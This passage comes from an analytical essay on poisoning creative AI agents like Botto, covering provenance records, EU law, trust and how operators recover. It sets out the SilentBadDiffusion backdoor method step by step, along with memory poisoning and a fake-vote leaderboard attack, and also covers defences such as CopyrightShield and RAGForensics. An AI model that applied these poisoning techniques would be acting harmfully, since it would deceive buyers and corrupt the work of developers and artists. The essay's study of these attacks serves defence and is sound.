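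The green harbour therefore passes the provenance check, because the agent did make it on that date and from that prompt. C2PA acknowledges that a valid credential shows that the record is well formed, untampered with and signed by a recognised party, but not that its contents are true.

A manifest would still reveal changes to the finished file, because the hash would no longer match. It protects less well against a forger who makes a new picture in the agent's name. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the ordinary signature comes from the software or hardware vendor, so two people using the same program could both get valid signatures from that vendor. An agent's operator can add a separate identity assertion, which proves control of a particular digital identity and states that identity's role in the work.

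The prompt may be the most useful part for an investigator. If the recorded prompt specifies acid green, the cause probably lies in the memory or in whatever else shaped the prompt. If it specifies grey and the picture is green, the image model or a style file is a more likely cause. But the prompt is available only if the operator includes it, and version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification encourages software makers to let creators choose what to disclose. Someone can also redact an assertion later, as long as the manifest records the redaction.

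C2PA also runs a programme that assesses how well signing software protects its keys and the data it signs. This makes it harder to tamper with a picture between generation and signing, but it doesn't help if the poison reached the agent months earlier.

### Watermarks and blockchain records

A manifest can get lost when a website strips the metadata from an image file. C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", which can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. Either can help a viewer find the lost manifest in a database. A watermark hides information in the pixels, such as an identifier or a reference to a stored manifest. A fingerprint is a set of numbers computed from the picture's existing features.

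A recovered manifest contains the same statements as the original, so it reveals no more about poisoning. A watermark that an operator adds after generation also looks the same whether or not the model was poisoned. Fingerprints match near-duplicates as well as exact copies, so if an artist works in series, two very similar harbour images might be hard to tell apart.

Botto's blockchain records hold each work's title, description and metadata, and link to the image file on IPFS, a file-sharing network that calculates a file's address from its hash. A buyer can therefore check that a downloaded picture is the one the team minted. The blockchain also shows when the team minted it and from which account, and that record is very difficult to change later.

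A work's provenance records would look normal even if fake votes had chosen it or a planted article had inspired it. If poisoned text made the description false, the blockchain would preserve the false description too. Botto's documentation describes its outputs as "unaltered by human hands", which would still be literally true of a picture from a poisoned model, because the attacker altered the data, not the picture.

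Botto's members have discussed using zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a particular model file produced a picture from a particular prompt and random seed, without revealing the file. Such a proof would rule out secret retouching by the team, which matters because the project forbids human interference. But the proof would be equally valid if someone had tampered with the model.

### Records of data, models and votes

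Data lineage covers what happened before the picture was made. The operator or developer records the hash, source and date of each input, then signs the list. Each kind of record helps with some of the four entry points.

| Record | Entry point | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed dataset snapshot | Base model | Which pictures and captions were in the training data | Pictures that someone poisoned before the snapshot |
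| Signed model file | Base model, downloaded files | That the file is the one its publisher signed | A dishonest publisher, or an honest one who trained on poisoned data |
| Log of style files | Downloaded files | Which files the agent used for each work, and at what strength | Hidden behaviour inside a file |
| Log of retrieved items | References and memory | Which entries the model received for each work | Whether the entries were true |
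| Log of votes | Audience feedback | Which accounts voted for what, and which votes trained the taste model | Whether the accounts belong to different people |

A dataset's owner can use a Merkle tree to reduce the collection to one number. The owner hashes each picture with its caption, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until only one is left. Changing any picture changes the final hash. To prove that one picture belongs to a collection of 600 million, the size of LAION-Aesthetic, the owner supplies about 30 other hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte.

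A signed snapshot of the training data is mainly useful after someone discovers an attack. If researchers publish the hashes of a set of poisoned pictures, every developer with a snapshot can check whether their model trained on those exact files. But a snapshot doesn't filter out poisoned images. If an artist posts Nightshade images before a developer scrapes the site, the developer will hash and sign them along with everything else. If someone buys an expired domain and replaces the images it hosted, a snapshot protects against the change only if the dataset's owner took it beforehand.

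Signatures on model files have a similar limit. They would expose an attacker who took over an uploader's account but didn't have the signing key, but not one who made a tampered style file and signed it as its publisher. People also fine-tune, merge and re-upload shared image models, and *Awakening the Hydra* notes that later users typically can't verify a changed model's integrity. A signature from the last uploader shows nothing about the earlier steps unless the record also lists the parent files and their hashes.

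C2PA's format allows custom assertions, so an operator could add the hashes of the model, the style files and the retrieved entries to each picture's manifest, though the specification doesn't require it. If a company offers a model only through an online service, the operator can't hash the weights and has to record whatever name and version the company gives.

Source labels in an agent's memory need particular care when the agent writes some of the entries. *Artism* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated artists that each have their own memory and converse on a social network.

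The system tracks where the content of those memories comes from, but the simulated artists still sometimes contradict the documented views of the real people they represent. Another part of the system writes criticism of invented art movements and adds it to its own knowledge base. If that text were labelled only "art criticism", a reader couldn't tell from the label that a machine wrote it. The harbour painter's session logs likewise need to be labelled as the agent's own writing, and an append-only memory would preserve that label.

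### SilentBadDiffusion

A complete and accurate dataset record can still mislead. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (ICML 2024) used an attack called SilentBadDiffusion to make image models reproduce pictures that did not appear whole in the training data.

The hypothetical attacker owns the copyright in a picture and wants to sue a developer for copying it. The attacker can't control training but can get images into the training data, for example by buying expired domains.

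1. A multimodal language model lists the main visual elements of the protected picture and describes each with a phrase. The test pictures had about five elements each on average.
2. A segmentation model cuts out each element.
3. A language model writes new captions, each containing one of the phrases, and an inpainting model paints a different scene around the matching element.
4. A copy detector, SSCD, compares each new image with the protected picture. The attacker regenerates any image that is too similar.
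5. The developer trains on the images without knowing about the attack. The attacker then enters a prompt that combines all the phrases, and the model puts the elements back together.

SSCD turns pictures into vectors and measures the cosine similarity between them. Wang and colleagues followed earlier research in treating a score above 0.5 as a copy. If F is this score, x* is the protected picture and D is the set of poisoned images, the attacker wants

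F(output, x*) > 0.5, while F(x, x*) stays below a lower limit τ for every x in D

In the tests on Pokémon pictures, the closest poisoned image had an average similarity score of 0.44. The closest clean image in the dataset scored 0.49, because many Pokémon look alike. A filter that removed the most similar images would often have removed clean ones first.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and targeted 20 pictures in each of two settings. One used 843 Pokémon images. The other used pictures made with the image generator Midjourney as the protected works and images from LAION as the clean data. For each attack, they generated 100 pictures with the trigger prompt. When poisoned images made up 10% of the training data, 33% of the Pokémon outputs and 48% of the Midjourney outputs counted as copies. At 5%, the rates were 9% and 17%.

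Those poisoning levels are very high for a real dataset, so the team also added more clean images while keeping the number of poisoned ones at an average of 118.

| Clean images | Poisoned share | Outputs that copied the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

With 60,000 clean images, about one in 88 triggered pictures was a copy. That would be a poor rate for most attacks, but someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit can keep generating until a copy appears. The results don't show what would happen with hundreds of millions of clean images.

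More capable versions of the model were generally easier to attack. With 10% poisoning, the copying rate for Midjourney pictures rose from 18% in Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 48% in version 1.4, then fell to 45% in version 1.5. Wang and colleagues think this is because more capable models are better at combining several elements from a prompt. All five versions are old, so the trend may not continue in newer designs. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models had about the same FID and CLIP scores as models trained on clean data.

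SilentBadDiffusion shows that a model can reproduce a picture that isn't in its training data, which weakens two common arguments about originality. A developer accused of copying can use a hashed snapshot to support the claim that the training data contains no copy of the picture, but this doesn't prove that the model couldn't have copied it. An artist also can't always use a near-perfect copy to prove that the developer trained on the original.

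The protected picture is not entirely absent from the training data, however, because the poisoned images contain pieces cut from it. A court wouldn't decide infringement by an SSCD score, and copying a substantial part of a work can infringe copyright even when the rest is new. A developer would also have a strong reply if they could show that the copyright owner had planted the pieces. Records of when and where the developer downloaded each image could help show that.

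Nobody has tested the attack on a creative agent. Botto would be very unlikely to combine all the trigger phrases by chance, since its prompts contain random words. An agent with a poisoned memory might be easier to steer towards them, for instance if a planted note described the elements they name as its signature scene. The attack also needs a picture with separable elements, so it may not work on an agent that makes abstract pictures. Wang and colleagues left attacks on style for future work.

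Later research has made the attack more efficient. SilentBadDiffusion never produced a copy with only six poisoned images, but Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, developed two variants that did. One copied its target in 12.7% of outputs and the other in 0.23%.

### Tracing pictures to their training data

Finding the images behind such a copy requires training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training item influenced an output. The direct way would be to retrain the model without one picture and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every picture. A method called TRAK estimates the answer from gradients. The gradient for a training picture z is the direction in which z pushes the model's weights. TRAK compresses it into a shorter vector φ(z), does the same for the suspicious output x, and calculates

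τ(z, x) = φ(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ φ(z)

The matrix K, built from the vectors of all the training pictures, corrects for directions that many of them share. A high score suggests that z helped produce x.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested TRAK, two adaptations of it for diffusion models, and their own method, *CopyrightShield*, on Stable Diffusion models poisoned with SilentBadDiffusion. CopyrightShield first isolates the suspicious elements so that backgrounds don't affect the score. In the table, precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged. "Mixed" means that the clean data were web images and the targets were Midjourney pictures.

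| Method | Pokémon: precision | Pokémon: recall | Mixed: precision | Mixed: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 46% | 42% | 53% | 43% |
| Journey TRAK | 50% | 46% | 54% | 44% |
| D-TRAK | 58% | 49% | 61% | 48% |
| CopyrightShield | 77% | 60% | 88% | 57% |

CopyrightShield was tested on data in which 10% of the images were poisoned, and its precision would be much lower if poison were rarer. The mixed results imply that the method wrongly flagged about 0.8% of clean images. At that rate, a search through 60,000 clean images and 118 poisoned ones would flag about 500 clean images and 67 poisoned ones. A person could check these in a day, but a flag alone would be poor evidence against whoever supplied the image. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best results in their tests, so the method may perform worse on new data.

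They then retrained the models with a penalty for learning from the flagged images. In the same tests, the copying rate fell from 65% to 31% for Pokémon and from 52% to 22% for the mixed data. Even at the lower rates, an attacker who needs only one copy would still succeed easily.

Attribution also takes a lot of computation and storage for a large base model. It requires the weights, the full training data and a gradient for every picture, and computing the gradients takes at least one more pass through the dataset. If each gradient were compressed to a vector of 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, the vectors for 600 million pictures would fill about 4.9 terabytes. An operator who only downloaded the model usually has no copy of the training data. The method is far more practical for a style file that the operator trained on a few dozen pictures.

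### Tracing entries in a memory

Tracing is easier in a retrieval system because it can list what it gave the model. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called RAGForensics that starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the five entries closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer. It removes the entries that are, retrieves again, and continues until it has five that aren't.

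RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly across three question sets and three attacks. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% when attackers who knew about the method added the correct answer to their texts, or a sentence to the effect that the text would lead to that answer.

The tool is inexpensive to run. If five planted texts rank above all the clean ones, it makes ten judgements, five to remove the planted texts and five to confirm the next entries. With 40 planted texts, it makes 45. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, for most of the tests.

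They compared the tool with a version of Poison Forensics adapted to retrieval. The original method traces a classifier's mistake to its training data by sorting the data into clusters and repeatedly setting aside those that did not contribute to the mistake. The adapted version correctly classified only 67% to 83% of texts against PoisonedRAG, the attack that plants false statements, but 98% to 100% when the planted texts contained direct instructions.

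These retrieval tests all used text and question answering, so they are only indirect evidence about an image-making agent. A bigger problem is that RAGForensics has to start from a wrong answer. Its language model is told to ignore whether an entry is true and check only whether it supports the reported answer, which works when the answer is known to be false. If the harbour painter's operator asked which entries led to green, the tool would probably find the false newsletter item and the session logs that repeated it, but it would flag a sincere decision to try green in the same way.

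In a small version of a rollback test, the tool can remove the flagged entries and rerun the query. If the answer stays the same, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cause lies elsewhere, such as in the language model's own training. The tool can't trace untargeted attacks, which cause varied errors instead of one chosen answer, so it might not help with an agent whose work has simply become worse.

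### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, gives systems on the market before that date extra time, apparently until 2 December 2026.

A manifest or watermark could help a provider meet this duty. The mark shows that an AI system made or altered the picture, but not whether that system was poisoned. Article 50 also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but the disclosure for an obviously artistic work can be made in a way that doesn't spoil its display.

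A manifest doesn't necessarily show whether developers may train on a picture either. The C2PA specification has no standard assertion about text and data mining, though other organisations can create their own. C2PA (2026) clarified this after an EU consultation referred to such assertions.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites in the summary, but not every picture, so a hundred poisoned images would not show up in it. Some smaller image models may not need a summary, because the Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose only if its training took more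 than 10²³ calculations.

None of these duties requires a provider or an agent's operator to disclose poisoning. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against data poisoning, but that category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and wouldn't normally include a creative agent. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities, but the Act defines these by harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a corrupted art style wouldn't qualify. A seller who knew about the poisoning and misled a buyer about the work could still face a claim under contract or consumer law.

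## What does poisoning do to trust in an agent known for a consistent practice?

A poisoned agent still makes its own work, so buyers can continue to trust that a picture comes from the agent named on it, but not that it was made the way the operator describes or that later pictures will look as they expect. Covert steering breaks the operator's promise even if the pictures get better. Botto's art brought in about $1.84 million in 2025, so a lot of money can depend on this trust, though the figure doesn't show how buyers would react to losing it. After an attack, an operator can work out which pictures it affected, label them and restore a clean version of the agent. People may still disagree about whether the restored version is the same artist.

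### Origin, process and consistency

A buyer relies on a work's origin (the named agent made it), its process (the agent made it in the way the operator describes) and the agent's consistency (later works will be about as good and recognisably by the same artist). Unlike forgery, poisoning doesn't normally break trust in origin, which is why the green harbours in the earlier example passed a provenance check.

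The table shows what happens to the other two. Its entries are inferences from experiments on separate components, because researchers have not run these attacks on a whole creative agent.

| Attack | Trust in the process | Trust in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures in a base model's training data | Mostly survives, unless the attacker was aiming at this agent | Fails for the affected words |
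| Backdoor in a style file | Fails for pictures made with the trigger | Survives until the trigger appears |
| False text in the agent's memory | Fails if the operator promises verified facts | Can fail within a few sessions |
| Votes from fake accounts | Fails, because the votes don't come from separate people | Can fail slowly, over months |

How badly the process fails depends on what the operator promised. If the operator said only that an AI made the pictures, that is still true after any of these attacks. If the operator said that the agent uses a public model exactly as its developer released it, that is also still true, even if the developer trained the model on poisoned pictures. Botto's team promises much more.

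Viewers can see for themselves when an agent's work becomes inconsistent, but someone has to tell them if the process behind it was compromised. A collector could enjoy a picture of a green harbour for years and feel cheated only after learning that the green came from poisoned training data.

### Botto's rule against human interference

Botto's documentation forbids direct human interference in making the work, including any "human guidance other than the voting". According to the documentation, the prompts are random, no real-world pictures serve as starting images, and Botto controls the selection. Klingemann enforces the rule as the project's "Guardian". The documentation lists one temporary exception, which let members choose the text for each work. Botto has since taken over that task.

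Suppose a collector with excellent taste invents a dozen essays on Dutch still life and plants them where Botto's research software will find them. The pictures improve and sell for more. The collector has guided the work by something other than votes, yet none of the specific bans in the documentation clearly applies, because the collector hasn't retouched a picture or typed a prompt, and Botto still makes the selection.

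In *Inside the BottoDAO*, Simon Hudson, the project's co-lead, told Meier that people often ask why they can't just prompt Botto. He called that "antithetical to Botto's autonomy". Planting an essay is a slow, secret way of prompting, and it is still a breach even if the pictures improve.

The rule became harder to apply in July 2025, when Botto's prompts began to draw on outside articles and audience comments, because someone could now argue that the process invites outside guidance. A fairer reading is that members agreed to let Botto follow art news, not material invented to steer it. The Botto proposal they approved doesn't settle the point, since its section on risks discusses the uncertainty of innovation but not tampered data. The team could remove the doubt by extending the rule to covert steering through data.

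Votes are a harder case because the rules allow a wealthy member to spend every available point on one picture, yet Hudson told Meier that heavy use of large holdings damages Botto's autonomy. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a small group of large holders often decides votes in DAOs generally.

Turnout is also lower than many buyers might assume. Hudson put it at around 100 to 200 people in a typical week, far below the 5,000 active members that Chung and Holland report. A buyer who imagines thousands of people choosing each work is mistaken about the process even when nobody is attacking it. Publishing the number of voters beside each winning picture would correct this and make fake accounts easier to spot, since 150 new ones would roughly double the turnout.

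### Botto's sales and standing

Botto's first work sold in October 2021 for 79.421 ether (a cryptocurrency), then worth about $325,000. Three years later, Botto (2024) reported total sales of more than $4 million from 140 pieces. The total had passed $6 million by March 2026.

In its review of 2025, Botto gives the year's revenue as 644.735 ether, or about $1.84 million, before marketplace fees. This includes sales of 49 works from the weekly auctions and a separate release of code-based art. It also includes 100 ether from *Err Hold*, a work from Botto's first period, and 22.03 ether in resale royalties. *Err Hold* and the royalties make up 19% of the revenue.

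Botto still earns money from older work, and a poisoning scandal could change the prices of pictures the attack didn't affect. Buyers might lose interest in Botto altogether, or they might pay more for works that clearly predate the attack.

Chung and Holland report that bids in the 2025 weekly auctions ranged from 1 to 100 ether, but Botto's review lists the 100-ether sale separately from the weekly works, so the usual top price was probably lower. For the Sotheby's sale of October 2024, Botto reports $351,600 "across six lots", while ArtPro's *Exorbitant Stage*, an auction database entry, gives the same total but lists only five of the six as sold. All five sold for more than their estimates.

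Botto also has some standing outside the crypto market. It has had solo exhibitions in New York, Los Angeles, London and Lisbon, and was a finalist for the first Phillips London Digital Art Award. At Art Basel Hong Kong in March 2026, the team offered 20 video works for at least $12,000 each. Hudson told Chung and Holland that he didn't know how repeatable this success was, so Botto's sales are a poor guide to what other agents could earn or lose.

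Some collectors seem to care about the process at least as much as the pictures. In the panel discussion that Verse published, the collector and generative artist Robert Allen said Botto's code-based works weren't state of the art. He still found them valuable, because the value of art also lies in "the story and process behind it". For a buyer like Allen, a secret poisoning campaign could make a picture less valuable even if it looked no worse.

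Bjørn Staal, another artist on the panel, considered the people behind Botto the real artists. On his view, poisoning Botto means tampering with their work, and buyers are mainly trusting them. Hudson partly agrees about the trust, telling Meier that people give Botto the benefit of the doubt because they already trust Klingemann. That trust is a reason to believe the team's account of what it did, but a weaker reason to believe that the data is clean, because an honest team can unknowingly download a tampered file.

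### The nearest known cases

Botto's governance records describe disputes over voting power, but no poisoning. The best-known case of the public corrupting an AI system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack.

Tay is only a loose comparison. Some of its worst posts repeated what users had told it to say, which requires no learning. The abuse was obvious within hours, and nobody had bought Tay's posts as art. A creative agent's pictures could change over months in a way that looks like ordinary development, and collectors could buy dozens of them before anyone became suspicious.

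*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested an attack closer to a slow voting campaign. It used an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. An attacker could identify which model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy, then consistently vote for or against that model. About a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings if the site had no protection against bots.

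Someone trying to push Botto towards a style could skip the identification step, because the style is visible in the picture. They might need to recognise a particular image model's pictures if they wanted to help that model crowd out Botto's others. Both points are inferences from the experiment, which changed a ranking, whereas votes on Botto also change its later work.

### When does influence become poisoning?

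Artists have always worked under outside influence. Dealers ask for more of what sells, and critics praise one period over another. In Fortune's *An ‘inverse cyborg’ named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025), Klingemann acknowledged that Botto's voters, too, may be torn between what they like and what they think will sell. An agent that switches from grey to green after reading a newsletter might therefore seem to have done nothing unusual.

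One reply is that legitimate influence differs from poisoning because the people responsible for the work agree to the influence, others can find out about it, and someone can undo it if it goes wrong. A study of human artists gives some support to the first two conditions.

For *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters annually from 2021 to 2025. Thirteen took part every year, and 14 took part in 2025. Most were professionals in games, publishing or design. In 2022, many dismissed AI pictures as soulless or as collages of other people's work. By 2024, several used AI for backgrounds, colour references or rough sketches but kept the final decisions for themselves.

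One hobbyist said in 2022, "My name used to guarantee originality. Now it might not." By 2025 she had settled on a fixed sequence in which she sketched by hand, let AI fill in the base colours, corrected whatever looked wrong and painted the final details herself. She said it was the only way the drawing still felt like hers. Another painter used AI for backgrounds and sometimes for rough layouts, but never for a character's face, because she felt she would otherwise be approving someone else's work.

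These painters changed how they worked without giving up authorship, and it seems to have mattered that they chose the limits themselves. But their consent wasn't always free. One said in 2024 that he had "no choice" because his colleagues already used AI. If pressure from employers and colleagues can count as normal influence, so can pressure from an agent's market.

Applying this study to agents is an inference. Its sample was also small and self-selected, and the researchers asked painters, not buyers, what they would accept. Still, it suggests that an agent can change a great deal without losing its claim to its work, as long as somebody with the right to decide has agreed to the change.

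Botto's move into code-based art in 2024 and 2025, a much larger change than a new palette, fits this pattern. Allen was sceptical when the team announced it but changed his mind after watching the process. The team had said what it was doing, members could comment on the results, and the experiment ran separately from the weekly pictures. None of this was true of the false newsletter item about the harbour painter's palette.

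Each of the three conditions has problems, though. An agent like Botto can't consent as a painter can, so its operator and community have to consent for it, and the largest holders may outvote everyone else. BottoDAO's *Mission & Mandate* commits members to respecting Botto's autonomy but also describes a constant negotiation between their influence and its independence. The limits members agree on this year may change next year.

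People also don't expect full disclosure from human artists, who may not know where an idea came from. A reasonable standard is for an agent to disclose the kinds of input it uses and keep a record of each specific input. Meng and colleagues likewise suggest separating private records of the work from what an artist shows the public.

Reversibility is the weakest test of whether an influence is legitimate. A painter's training can be legitimate even though nobody can make the painter forget it, and an easily reversed attack is still an attack. Reversibility mainly determines how much harm a mistake or an attack can do.

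Deception may be a better dividing line. A publicist who sends an honest press release to an art newsletter is trying to influence its readers, including any agents. But one who invents an artist's "signature palette", or votes through 50 false identities, succeeds only because others believe something untrue. This also fits the case of the collector with excellent taste, since Botto's members never agreed to invented essays on Dutch still life, even if they might have welcomed real ones.

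### What an operator can do after discovering poisoning

Suppose the harbour painter releases one picture a week. The false newsletter item entered its memory in week 10, the agent first retrieved it in week 12, and the operator confirmed the cause in week 30. The operator could respond in five steps.

1. Freeze releases. The operator also stops the agent from adding to its memory or learning from new votes, and copies all the logs before changing anything.
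2. Date the onset. The pictures from weeks 1 to 11 came before the agent used the false note. The 19 pictures from weeks 12 to 30 need checking.
3. Label the affected works. Suppose the session logs show that 15 of the 19 used the false note or an entry based on it. The operator labels those "affected". The other four are "possibly affected" if they used earlier green pictures as starting points.
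4. Restore a clean version. The operator removes the false note and everything that depends on it, then checks the new pictures against the old reference before releasing any.
5. Tell the holders. Each owner learns which label applies, what the evidence is and what remains uncertain.

Some attacks are harder to date than others. If the fault is in a base model or style file, the affected period starts when the operator installed it. A voting campaign has no such clear start. The operator could use the first week the suspicious accounts voted, but would have to treat every later picture as possibly affected, because the taste model learned from those votes.

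The label should describe what happened without calling the work a fake, since the agent did make it. An operator can't rewrite a blockchain record, but can publish a signed list of affected works. Deleting the pictures would be worse, because it would destroy evidence and some owners may want to keep them.

Botto's rules could slow some of these steps. A freeze would interrupt the weekly auctions and the voters' income. Hudson told Meier that members were already debating whether to hold works back in a weak market, which suggests they might consider a pause. Under a 2024 rule, Klingemann can add image models on his own authority only at the start of a 13-week period. Replacing a poisoned model mid-period would apparently require a vote, unless the project treated it as an emergency repair. Agreeing on an emergency procedure beforehand would avoid an argument during an attack.

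The 2025 proposal for Botto's memory describes "sandboxing", in which the team tries out new processes without adding the results to Botto's official body of work. The team could test a restored version in the same way.

The operator also has to decide when to tell people. If it announces the problem early, it may raise a false alarm or prompt an attacker to hide evidence, but if it waits, owners can resell affected works without knowing about the problem. A short notice when the freeze begins, followed by a full account later, would reduce these risks.

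Refunds would be complicated for a project like Botto because it shares the proceeds of each sale between its voters and its treasury. In 2025, it set aside 138.3 ether for active members, about 21% of its revenue. If a buyer returned an affected work, the treasury would have to cover the voters' share or try to recover it from the voters, who might include the attacker.

### Who is responsible?

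The attacker is the most obviously responsible party but may be anonymous. The others who might be held responsible are the model's developer, the agent's operator and the community that votes, but none of them controls the whole system.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that shared control of this kind makes responsibility hard to assign. An agent's steps vary by chance, its behaviour changes with earlier exchanges, and its independence depends on the task. The person and the agent also respond to each other's output, and after enough rounds nobody may be able to tell who contributed which parts of a work. They conclude that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent because the two can't be separated.

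The argument is persuasive about who deserves credit for a picture, since nobody could say what share of a Botto work is due to the voters, the prompts or the image model. Responsibility for poisoning is a narrower question. An investigator needs to know which component carried the poison and who could reasonably have prevented it, and can often identify the component with a rollback test, without working out each contributor's share of the picture.

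| Poisoned component | Who controls it | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer trains it and the operator chooses it | The developer could filter the data, and the operator could test the model and keep older copies |
| Style file | The operator | Check the publisher's signature and inspect a large sample of pictures |
| Memory | The operator | Label the sources and check important claims |
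| Votes | The community sets the rules and the operator applies them | Make fake accounts expensive and watch for sudden changes in turnout |

Control doesn't always mean fault, since an operator who took every precaution in the table could still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. A developer who gives away a model may owe less to an artist's collectors than an operator who sells them the pictures and describes how the agent made them. Buyers have good reason to turn to the operator first, because the operator is usually the only one of the three who has made them a promise.

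The community's share is the hardest to judge. A member who holds 100 tokens and votes sincerely has almost no control, while someone whose votes regularly decide the result has a lot, as do members who defeat a rule that would have limited them. But formal votes may not show who was really in charge. Jake Brukhman of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, quoted in Fortune, wrote that about five years of experiments had shown that governance happens almost everywhere except on the blockchain. At Botto, members vote on policy, but only Klingemann works on the AI code.

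The members also gave only limited consent to the risks. The proposal that connected outside articles to the art engine presented the memory as a protection against manipulation but didn't list tampering as a risk. Botto's plans for 2026 include clearer "accountability paths", which suggests that the project doesn't consider the current division of responsibility settled.

### Is the restored agent the same artist?

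Hudson raised a version of this question with Meier. Language models improve quickly, so the team expects to replace the one that drives Botto, and he compared the result to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank over time. For the Hong Kong installation, the team planned to run the system with different language models in turn, keeping the image model, memory and overall design the same. Comparing the results could show how much of Botto's behaviour depends on the language model.

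Botto's team mostly places Botto's identity in its memory, which the team's review of 2025 calls "a durable sense of self" that persists as the models change. If that is right, replacing a poisoned image model would do little harm to Botto's identity, and restoring an old copy of its memory would do much more. But leaving a poisoned memory alone would make the attacker's false entries part of that identity.

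Hudson also describes the original weekly process of making, voting and selling as the spine of the project. If identity lies in that process, restoring a clean memory protects it, because the poisoning is what interrupted the process. If Staal is right that the people are the artists, they remain the same artists whichever copy they restore.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by correcting the agent's memory without erasing the episode. The harbour painter could keep its record of the green months, labelled as the result of a false note, and use it to answer questions about its history. The operator would keep that record out of the prompts for new pictures, because the language model might otherwise start imitating the green harbours again.

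The operator and the audience might also decide they like the green and, knowing where it came from, choose to keep it. From then on it would be an influence they have accepted. The earlier pictures would keep their labels, because nobody had made that choice when the agent painted them.
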